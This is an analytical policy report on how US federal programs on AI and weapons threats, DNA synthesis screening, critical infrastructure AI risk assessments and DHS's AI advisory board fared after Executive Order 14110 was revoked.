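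The spending bill became law on 30 April as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026). Congress kept the general ban on reorganization in section 513 but made an exception for moving the CWMD Office's functions. The moves had to follow a table in the explanatory statement, a document in which appropriators spell out how an agency should spend its money. The amounts below come from that statement, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, and the totals are sums of its separate entries.

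| Part of DHS | Functions received | Fiscal 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Mission and operational support ($79.0 million); Biological Support Program ($83.7 million); Securing the Cities ($34.5 million); training and exercises ($19.6 million) | $216.7 million |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment and detection architecture ($33.2 million); National Biosurveillance Integration Center ($24.0 million) | $57.2 million |
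| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, technical forensics, detection development and their support staff | $54.4 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation portal monitors, rail detection and portable equipment | $42.1 million |
| Coast Guard | Handheld and portable detectors | $2.0 million |
| TSA | Portable detectors | $1.3 million |
| Secret Service | Portable detectors | $1.3 million |

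FEMA received more than half of the money and CISA received none, although the administration's plan would have given CISA the largest share and FEMA nothing. Research went to the Science and Technology Directorate instead of the Coast Guard.

The moves had begun by May 2026. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) cites a LinkedIn post in which Diana Tucker, the office's training manager, reported that her group had transferred to FEMA.

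### Who received the AI work

Congress did not explicitly assign the AI work to anyone. Neither the table nor the accompanying instructions on the CWMD Office mention AI, the 2024 report, or its recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, which lists the same transfers in rounded figures, has no AI item either.

The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, part of the Secretary's office, is the most likely to take over the work on AI and CBRN threats, because it received the risk assessment functions and DHS promised in 2024 to build AI into those assessments. Its staff could take up the subject without further permission, but whether they have done so is not publicly known. The Science and Technology Directorate could also study it with the research money it received. The administration's fiscal 2027 request includes AI security research in that directorate,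 but under cyber and infrastructure work, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*.

To keep the office's scattered functions coordinated, Congress told the Secretary to appoint a senior civil servant as coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats across the department. It also gave the Secretary 90 days, until 29 July 2026, to brief the appropriations committees on plans to ensure "no degradation" of those functions. No public record of the appointment or the briefing has come to light. A separate instruction in the Senate Appropriations Committee document calls for a briefing on the department's AI activities, but the topics it lists are progress on DHS's AI strategy and new uses of AI, not weapons threats.

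### The case for keeping the office and the case for splitting it

Callahan argued against closing the office in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill when the closure was still a rumor. She briefly cited the AI study as evidence that threats were becoming more accessible, but focused on the relationships the office supported. Local officials in Seattle told her that the BioWatch committees were the only setting where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and she credited that group with the first detection of COVID-19 on US soil. At the Indianapolis 500, the office had helped coordinate trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida. She feared that cities hosting the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics would have to scramble for equipment and expertise.

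She also argued that closing the office would save little, and the budget figures support this. The office received less than 0.5 percent of DHS's regular budget in fiscal 2025. Congress gave its successors about $375 million, a reduction of about $35 million, or 8 percent.

The same figures weaken her warning about host cities, since Congress moved the main programs and most of their money instead of ending them. Her argument about coordination is stronger, and it applies particularly to AI, where a useful assessment needs intelligence analysts, biologists, chemists and people who understand the models to work together. Callahan was defending her own former office, but the 2024 report is a fair example of what it could do by bringing them together.

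The administration has published much less in support of its side. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) noted in its fiscal 2026 description of the Secretary's account that the account was receiving money from the CWMD Office. The following year, OMB's *Department of Homeland Security* chapter of the budget gave a general aim of "returning other mission sets to core functions" while maintaining spending on the border. Neither passage explains why a separate office for these weapons had failed or was unnecessary.

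Coyle, who writes about chemical security, offered some of the missing reasons for moving the programs. Customs officers already use the radiation portals, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training, so he thought the moves could make practical and financial sense. He was less convinced by replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator, which he expected to reduce the work's influence within DHS. He also pointed out that the statute describing the office was still in force and that Congress needed to rewrite it.

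In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the administration proposed gathering the office's strategy, risk, intelligence, biosurveillance, research and grant functions in a new office within CISA, the Congressional Research Service found. That proposal makes it harder to defend dispersal as a principle. The request did not reflect the transfers that Congress had made for fiscal 2026. If Congress adopted it, many of the functions would move a second time, but they would be back in a single office, where an AI assessment like the one from 2024 would be easier to organize.

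### Why the closure was separate from the revocation

The CWMD Office was five years old when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and its budget did not depend on the order. Trump did not mention the office in the revocation order or in the order of 23 January 2025 on reviewing Biden's AI policies. The office kept operating, with money from Congress, for more than a year after both orders. The lapse in its authorization began under Biden.

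Congress could have dispersed the office in the same way with Biden's order still in force.

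## What happened to the biosecurity study and gene synthesis screening?

The biosecurity study and gene synthesis screening both continued after the revocation. The National Academies published its study of AI and biosecurity in March 2025, seven weeks after Trump revoked the order that had called for it. In November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA with a stricter policy. There is no public record that DHS ran the stress tests of screening that Biden's order required. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is now responsible for testing.

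### The study of AI and biosecurity

The National Academies carried out the study for the Department of Defense through a committee set up under three of their standing bodies, which deal with the life sciences, computing, and international security. The committee reviewed what existing tools could do, without running its own experiments, and published its conclusions as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The National Academies held three online briefings for Congress between March and May 2025. In a chapter on using AI to improve biosecurity, the committee cited Executive Order 14110, which had by then been revoked.

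The committee focused on AI-enabled biological tools, meaning models trained on biological data, rather than on chatbots. The National Academies summary gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures determined by experiment.

In early 2025, AI biological models were much better at designing single molecules than at designing anything as complex as a virus. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* described them as limited in how well they could model and predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection causes disease. One reason was a shortage of data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) says the committee found few good datasets outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The committee therefore treated new biological data as the leading indicator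 of what AI would be able to do next.

Based on that finding, the committee recommended an "if-then" approach. Agencies would decide in advance which observable developments should make them act, and watch for those instead of restricting the tools broadly. For example, a large new dataset on a family of viruses might prompt a new assessment of the models that could be trained on it. There is no public sign that any agency has drawn up a list of such triggers.

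The biosecurity study's findings about capability are now dated, and later assessments mostly describe a greater risk. Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that advances in generative AI now touch nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, including the design of pathogens. That claim doesn't establish how much AI helps at each step. The spring 2026 edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, was more restrained. It found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools since the previous edition in March, and noted that AI coding agents were making computational biology accessible to more people.

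The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which some users got past biosecurity safeguards on its models. Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm, so the case is better evidence about the safeguards than about any weapons threat.

General-purpose models have also become a larger part of the problem than the committee's focus on specialist tools suggests. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), gives general-purpose models far more space than biological tools in its chapter on prevention.

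### What screening is for

Screening takes place before a company ships an order for DNA. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, staff look into any match, and the company checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the material. Mehta and Hopkins explain that policymakers concentrate on this step because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical genetic material, whether a person or an AI model produced the design.

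*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts that false alarms in screening were already a problem in 2008, and that expert review of each match became harder to afford as the price of DNA fell. Federal guidance issued in 2010 was voluntary, although the main suppliers largely followed it. By 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

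A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute suggested how the government could tighten gene synthesis screening without a new law. Federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of customers, so requiring them to buy only from companies that screen would give suppliers a strong reason to do so. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) introduced this requirement in 2024.

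### The 2024 framework and its replacement

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was due to take effect in two stages. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned dates as 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026.

The revocation came three months before the first stage. Mehta and Hopkins say that it called the framework's standing into question, because Biden's order had created the framework. But Trump did not withdraw the framework, and on 5 May 2025 he ordered OSTP to revise or replace it, which implies that it still existed. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, although *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* attributes the revocation to the May order.

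The May order, Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), deals mainly with research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It gave OSTP 90 days to produce a framework with a "commonsense approach" to screening. It also called for enforcement terms in funding agreements and a review at least every four years. The deadline passed in early August 2025 with no new framework. For the next fifteen months, researchers had rules that the government had said it would change. The health department's preparedness office posted a notice of the planned change on its page about the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It is unclear how strictly funding agencies applied the 2024 terms in the meantime.

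The delay had little to do with the revocation, because the May order gave OSTP a separate instruction. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts at the Department of Health and Human Services stalled important biosecurity work, but do not blame the cuts for the missed deadline.

The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. In NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan call it a workable system with real penalties. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says the main change is that the government verifies suppliers instead of letting them vouch for themselves. The table compares the two sets of rules. Nucleotides are the chemical units of DNA, and benchtop synthesizers are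 machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory.

| Feature | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides at first, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mainly the supplier's own attestation | NIST verifies the screening system; the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers |
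| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorized |
| Who tests the screening | DHS, under Executive Order 14110 | NIST |
| Last stage begins | October 2026 (planned) | October 2027 |

Under the new policy, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. These penalties make the 2026 policy, as written, stronger than Biden's framework, though full implementation will come a year later than the last stage of the older plan.

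*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that the journal *Science* collected. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved of the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one measure among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

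### The AI Action Plan's proposals

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, came out while OSTP was supposed to be rewriting the framework. The administration made three recommendations on biosecurity in it:

- Require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation.
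- Have OSTP bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.
- Build tests of AI models for national security risks, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other agencies.

The November 2026 policy largely carries out the first recommendation. There has been less progress on the data-sharing proposal. Companies must now report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to NTI. But there is no public record of OSTP having set up an exchange through which one supplier learns that another has turned a customer away.

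### Who the rules leave out

Trump's May 2025 order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. The November policy encourages this but does not require it. Estimates suggest that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, so a funding rule covers most of the market. But about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

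Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes they will. But suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut companies that do. Only Congress can close this gap completely. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening.

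Large suppliers including Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills, which is unusual for companies facing regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that a mandate would write into law what responsible companies already do, and would force foreign suppliers to do the same if they wanted American customers. The effect on foreign suppliers is plausible because US buyers account for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of purchases worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins also support a mandate, but they warn that big companies can more easily afford to comply, so badly written rules could protect them from smaller competitors.

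NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The stress tests

Biden's order divided the technical work between NIST and DHS. Under section 4.4(b)(ii), NIST had to work with industry on specifications for good screening and on ways to check that suppliers met them. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, asked in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* whether the government would have a way to update the framework when the stress tests assigned to DHS exposed weaknesses.

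DHS probably never began testing. Its only known product is the initial framework that the White House reported in October 2024. No test results have appeared since, nor have any of the annual reports that DHS was supposed to send the White House. The first report would have been due around October 2025, but the revocation removed that requirement nine months earlier. DHS may have done some testing privately, but it has not said so. Of the biological work in section 4.4, this is the clearest case of a task that the revocation ended before it produced much.

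NIST continued its half of the work, which it had started in February 2024 with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit. It was still updating its program page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, in August 2026. The November policy builds on this work and gives NIST the other half too. NIST will write the standards, verify screening systems against them, and probe systems and suppliers for weaknesses as an adversary would ("red-teaming"). Neither NTI nor CITI Program mentions a testing role for DHS.

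Combining the two jobs should make it easier for NIST to correct a standard when a test exposes a fault. But NIST will be judging its own standards, whereas DHS would have been an outside examiner.

NIST must also maintain the list of sequences that count as dangerous and the algorithm for identifying them. In 2010, federal health officials declined to compile such a list because they knew of no objective way to choose sequences beyond those of organisms the law already regulated. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

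NIST's duties under the policy depend on whether funding is available. Endy told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and that funding for the work is uncertain.

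## What happened to the yearly assessments of critical infrastructure?

Federal agencies completed one round of yearly assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure, in January 2024. The second round was due by the end of January 2025, but Trump revoked the order requiring the assessments less than two weeks before that deadline. No public record shows that any agency submitted an assessment for the second round.

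GAO had by then found that the first round lacked the information needed to rank the risks. DHS promised to fix its guidance by 31 March 2025, but its latest known estimate is 31 March 2027. DHS attributes the delay to a separate review of infrastructure policy that Trump ordered in March 2025.

### How the first round worked

Biden gave the nine sector risk management agencies 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to complete their first assessments. CISA held a workshop for them in early November 2023. According to GAO, CISA then sent them a template and a guide to risk categories in December, so they had at most two months to use both.

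The template had sections for the assessment method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to reduce them. Nearly all the agencies also consulted their sector coordinating councils, the self-run groups through which companies in a sector deal with the government. When GAO surveyed these councils, 17 of 18 said an agency had asked for their views on AI risk.

The agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for the elections subsector, which covers voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places.

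DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the 17 assessments, such as forecasting demand or detecting unusual events. Most sectors had used AI for work they had already partly automated, and expected to give it more complex work later. The agencies consistently expected attackers to use AI to improve and expand their existing cyber methods. Although GAO later found gaps in this first round of assessments, DHS drew on CISA's combined analysis of them for its April 2024 guidelines for operators.

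### What the auditors found

GAO carried out its audit between February and December 2024. Its staff used existing federal guidance to choose six activities that any sound assessment of AI risk should include, and they checked the list with outside experts and DHS. They then judged whether each assessment covered each activity fully, partly (at least one element but not all) or not at all.

| Activity | Assessments that covered it fully | The others |
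|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identify measures to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood of that happening, and the resulting harm. Most agencies covered everything except likelihood. Only one assessment included likelihood, and it must have lacked something else, since none was judged to have identified its risks fully.

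None of the 17 assessments included a level of risk, which GAO defined as a measure that combines likelihood with the size of the harm.

The agencies were much better at listing protective measures. One assessment recommended testing AI systems, adding backups, and installing a "kill switch" in case an attacker compromised a system. Another recommended tracking the sources of a model's data to make sure nobody had tampered with it. But agencies often failed to connect the measures to particular dangers. One agency described the risks of using AI to run communications networks and wrote that multiple strategies existed for keeping networks reliable, without naming any.

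These counts show which parts an assessment included, but not much about whether the contents were right. An agency could receive full credit for protective measures by naming some that would not work. GAO also withheld the sectors' names because the information might be sensitive, so the public cannot tell which sector the weakest assessment covered.

### Why a risk needs both likelihood and impact

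An invented example shows why the missing likelihoods matter. Suppose a water utility uses AI to control chlorine dosing and answer customers' calls, and also faces attackers who use AI. The last column gives the cost of each event multiplied by its chance of happening in a year.

| What could go wrong | Cost if it happens | Chance in a year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a sensor fault, the dosing system adds too little chlorine | $20 million | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 |
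| An attacker steals a password with an AI-written email and stops the pumps | $2 million | 1 in 20 | $100,000 |
| The phone assistant gives customers wrong information | $50,000 | 9 in 10 | $45,000 |

The chlorine failure ranks first if the utility looks only at cost, the phone assistant if it looks only at likelihood, and the stolen password if it combines the two. The order also depends on the estimates. If the chance of a chlorine failure were 1 in 50, its average yearly cost would be $400,000, four times that of the stolen password.

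Now suppose the utility can afford only one protective measure this year. A backup chlorine sensor and a stronger login system each cost $30,000 a year, and each would prevent 90 percent of the losses from the problem it addresses. The login system would save $90,000 a year on average. The sensor would save only $18,000, less than it costs, if the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, but $360,000 if the chance is 1 in 50. Without an estimate of that chance, the utility cannot tell whether the sensor is a poor purchase or the better of the two.

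A utility may reasonably want to spend more than averages alone would justify to prevent a rare disaster that could make thousands of people ill. But it still needs a rough idea of how rare the disaster is to decide how much more.

GAO said that agencies failed to match measures to risks partly because they had not worked out the level of risk. That explains why they could not decide which measures deserve the most money, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of simple matching. An agency can record that a backup sensor protects against a dosing failure without knowing how likely the failure is. Seven of the assessments included at least some matching without a full measure of risk, and the other ten probably could have too.

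### Why the first assessments fell short

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also said that AI was changing quickly and that they lacked data on how their sectors used it. CISA officials added that there was little history to judge the risks by, and that this might remain true for some time.

Most agencies had also followed the 2023 DHS template and guide, which left out likelihood, the level of risk, and how to match measures to risks.

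The guidance probably best explains the pattern in the results. Almost every agency did well on the three activities that had clear sections in the template (method, uses and protective measures), and no agency fully completed any activity that depended on parts missing from the template. If the short deadline had been the main problem, the gaps would probably have varied more between agencies.

The shortage of data is a better argument against precise probabilities than against estimating likelihood at all. Nobody in January 2024 could have calculated the yearly chance of an AI failure at a water plant from past cases. But an agency could have asked engineers to rate each risk low, medium or high and explain why, which would have been enough for a first ranking. GAO answered the argument about scarce data by saying that AI was developing too fast for the government to wait and react.

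### Preparing for the second round

CISA started work on the next round early. It briefed the agencies in May 2024 on the likely requirements and dates for 2025, held two workshops in July, and sent out new guidance with a revised template in August.

The August template filled most of the gaps. It had places for specific threats, weaknesses and consequences, including consequences that might spread to other sectors. Agencies were to link protective measures to particular uses of AI, and they could express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO concluded that the template still did not fully address likelihood or, as a result, the level of risk.

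CISA officials said they would hold another workshop in November 2024 and issue further guidance. They said the workshop was for the sectors CISA leads, and did not say whether the other agencies would receive the new material. CISA leads only eight of the 16 sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency leads water, the Department of Energy leads energy, and the Treasury leads finance, so some of the most important sectors might have missed the improvements. It is unclear whether CISA held the workshop or issued the guidance.

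In December 2024, GAO recommended that the Secretary of Homeland Security quickly close the remaining gaps in the guidance and template and share the changes with every sector agency. DHS agreed. It wrote that the August material would help agencies finish the second round by the end of January 2025, and that the department would issue the additional guidance by 31 March 2025.

The improved guidance would have arrived two months after the assessments it was supposed to improve. Even if Biden's order had stayed in force, the second round would probably have relied on the August template and had some of the same trouble with likelihood. The round due in January 2026 would have been the first under complete guidance.

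### Whether agencies submitted a second round

The agencies had at most eleven days left when Trump revoked the requirement. CISA had been preparing the agencies for months, so some had probably drafted their assessments, and a few may have submitted them early. An agency could also have submitted one after the revocation.

No public document confirms that any of this happened. This is only weak evidence that agencies submitted nothing, because the public learned about the first round mainly through a White House announcement and GAO's audit. The new administration had no obvious reason to announce that agencies had completed a task it had just cancelled, and GAO is not known to have audited a second round. The same uncertainty applies to the rounds that would have followed in January 2026 and 2027.

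The January 2021 defense law still gives the agencies a general duty to assess sector risks, and they can choose to cover AI when they do.

Another change made any later round of assessments harder. On 13 March 2025, DHS ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It acted under a February order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. Companies could still talk to their sector agencies, but they had less protection if they described weaknesses in their own systems, and AI risk assessments need that information.

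### The other instruction to assess risk: NSM-22

The revocation left in place a second presidential instruction on infrastructure risk, National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), dated 30 April 2024, three months after the first AI assessments were due. NSM-22, the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), replaced a 2013 directive from President Obama. It set out how the whole government should protect infrastructure against every kind of threat and made CISA's director the national coordinator.

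In NSM-22, Biden said that risk assessments must consider "likelihood, vulnerabilities, and consequences." This made likelihood, the main thing missing from the January 2024 assessments, a stated requirement. He also told the sector agencies to include emerging technology in their risk work, but he did not ask for a separate report on AI. According to GAO, DHS followed this in June 2024 with guidance telling the agencies to manage the risks and opportunities of AI.

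After the revocation, CISA could therefore have kept some of the work going by telling the sector agencies to cover AI risks, including their likelihood, in their general assessments under NSM-22. These would have been less focused than a yearly AI report, but would have involved the same agencies and sectors.

The assessments were also meant to feed into a national plan for managing infrastructure risk. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists this plan among the memorandum's milestones, due within a year and then every two years. The first deadline was 30 April 2025.

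### The review that paused NSM-22

On 18 March 2025, six weeks before that deadline, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025). In it, he wrote that states, localities and even individuals are best placed to lead emergency preparation, with federal support. The risks he listed included cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather.

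The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), says that the order requires a review of all federal policies on infrastructure, on preparedness, and on continuity, meaning how government keeps working in an emergency. A summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives three deadlines, which fell in 2025:

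- a national resilience strategy within 90 days, by mid-June
- the reviews of infrastructure and continuity policy within 180 days, by mid-September
- a national risk register within 240 days, by mid-November

The Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents the national security adviser was ordered to produce were still not available on 10 March 2026. A risk register might eventually provide some of the ranking that the AI assessments lacked, but it is not publicly known whether the register will cover AI.

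The law firm Wiley wrote in *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* that the review could bring large changes and affect communications, transportation, water and energy. Biden had written in NSM-22 that setting and enforcing minimum security requirements should be a primary responsibility of the federal government, but Trump wanted states and localities to take on more of the work.

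The case for local responsibility is reasonable for many hazards but weaker for AI. A county usually knows better than a federal department which of its roads flood, and its residents benefit first when it fixes them. But utilities in many states may buy AI tools built on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect all of them, and no single state would see the whole problem.

Some evidence suggests that states would also struggle with the analysis. The Congressional Research Service describes an older DHS program that asked states to nominate their most critical infrastructure. Some states declined to take part, and several said they lacked the expertise to model how complex systems fail. Those states were dealing with familiar infrastructure such as bridges and power stations. Estimating the likelihood of an AI failure would probably be harder, and the federal agencies did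 not manage to do it in 2024.

### The recommendation that is still open

GAO follows up on its recommendations and posts their status online. A May 2026 copy of its page on the AI assessments still listed the recommendation to DHS as open.

DHS had told GAO by February 2026 that work under NSM-22 was paused for the review ordered in Executive Order 14239. DHS did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026. Agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the changes, so DHS estimated that it would complete GAO's recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it had first promised.

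The explanation is partly convincing. The review could change the sectors, their lead agencies or the whole federal role, so DHS might reasonably have wanted to wait before writing detailed instructions. But CISA only needed to add an explanation of how to estimate likelihood and combine it with impact, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published general advice on risk assessment in 2012. CISA could have issued the addition as voluntary advice and revised it later.

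Trump signed the order only 13 days before the guidance was due, when a draft should have been nearly finished. DHS has not said publicly whether it shelved a draft or had stopped work earlier, after the revocation removed the assessments the guidance was intended for. Staff losses at CISA could also have contributed, though DHS did not mention them in the explanation that GAO published.

According to DHS, the guidance was delayed by Executive Order 14239, which is on a different subject, so the delay is not good evidence of the revocation's effect. The revocation and the order did reinforce each other, because the revocation removed the specific instruction to assess AI and the order led DHS to pause work under the general instruction.

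The open recommendation shows that DHS had not satisfied GAO that it had fixed the guidance and given it to every sector agency. Despite the delay, the government may have kept studying AI risks to infrastructure. A sector agency may have continued its own assessment under the 2021 law, and CISA may have shared improved guidance privately. Agencies can do this work without publishing it, as the first round of assessments showed.

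No newer status is known, nor is the outcome that DHS expected in June 2026. On 26 November 2026, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. The release's title and summary do not mention NSM-22 or the review, so they are not evidence that the pause has ended.

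If DHS meets its new date and someone restores the old January schedule, the first assessments to use complete guidance would arrive in January 2028, four years after the first round. The models infrastructure companies use will have changed a great deal by then. The January 2024 assessments predate most of the AI agents that can now carry out long tasks on their own, and an agent that can operate equipment poses different risks than a tool that only makes forecasts.

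### The proposal to make AI a sector of its own

The sector system was still in place in August 2026, with 16 sectors, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Johnson describes a report in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed making AI another sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include the most advanced models, the data centers that run them, and the makers of specialized chips.

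Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argued in the report that many sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. Separate assessments of water, energy and banking can easily miss this risk, because each covers the AI used in only one sector. CISA was supposed to catch such problems by comparing the 2024 assessments, but it could compare only what the agencies had sent.

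Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told Johnson that he expected the government would one day treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or within an existing one such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

The lead agency for a new AI sector would have a duty under the 2021 law to assess risks to AI companies and their data centers, but this would not fill the gap left by the revocation. A water utility that uses an AI system to control its chlorine would still belong to the water sector, and the Environmental Protection Agency would still need a way to judge how likely that system was to fail.

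## What happened to the advisory bodies?

In March 2025 DHS closed two bodies through which companies advised it on risks to infrastructure. One was the AI Safety and Security Board, which Biden had required in Executive Order 14110. The other was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which dated from 2006 and let companies and agencies work out advice in private. DHS closed both under a general order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and did not cite the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

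In July 2026, DHS set up ANCHOR-CI as a successor to the partnership council. Its scope includes AI only by implication, and it has no publicly known meetings. There is no known replacement for the AI Safety and Security Board.

### Who sat on the AI Safety and Security Board

Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the board in April 2024. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) cites section 4.3(a)(v) of Executive Order 14110 and section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act as its legal bases. Section 871(a) lets the Secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires most groups that advise the government to meet in public and announce their meetings beforehand. Mayorkas exempted the board, citing its sensitive subject.

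The board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote. Members served two-year terms, but the Secretary could dismiss them at any time.

Mayorkas started the AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. Fortune (2024) lists the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines, Kathy Warden of the defense company Northrop Grumman, and the governor of Maryland. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the mayor of Seattle, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The board therefore brought together the companies that build the most advanced models and some of the companies and governments that would depend on those models.

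The board first met in early May 2024 and planned to meet quarterly after that. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, members discussed infrastructure security and AI's effects on civil rights. GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* quotes Mayorkas telling reporters that the members saw civil rights as "part and parcel of safety." The board had met three times by October, roughly on schedule, and in November it endorsed the DHS framework on AI in infrastructure.

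Critics objected to the membership from the start. Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to oversee it, because many members led companies that could profit from the board's advice. The board could not make rules, which limits the danger. But in the November framework, DHS divided responsibility between AI developers and their customers, and several members had a direct financial interest in that division.

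A second complaint was about open models. DailyAI noted that the leading AI companies on the board sold closed models, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, who both favored open ones, were missing. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies. That explains Meta's exclusion but does not address the gap in expertise on open models. A power company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers has no supplier watching for misuse, so its risks differ from those of a company that rents access to a closed model.

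An article on CCStartup raised the more practical problem that the members did not all mean the same thing by AI. OpenAI sells language models, while Bastian praised tools that help an airline assign crews and predict turbulence. Advice that suited both would have to be quite general.

### How DHS closed the board in two steps

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees with immediate effect. He attributed the decision to a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, according to a copy of his memo quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. His stated reasons did not concern AI, and the memo also applied to committees on boating safety and airport security.

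Huffman's memo removed the committees' members but did not abolish the committees. For the next six and a half weeks, the AI Safety and Security Board still legally existed, with only the Secretary remaining as its chair. Kristi Noem, who became Secretary that month, could have filled it again by appointing new members.

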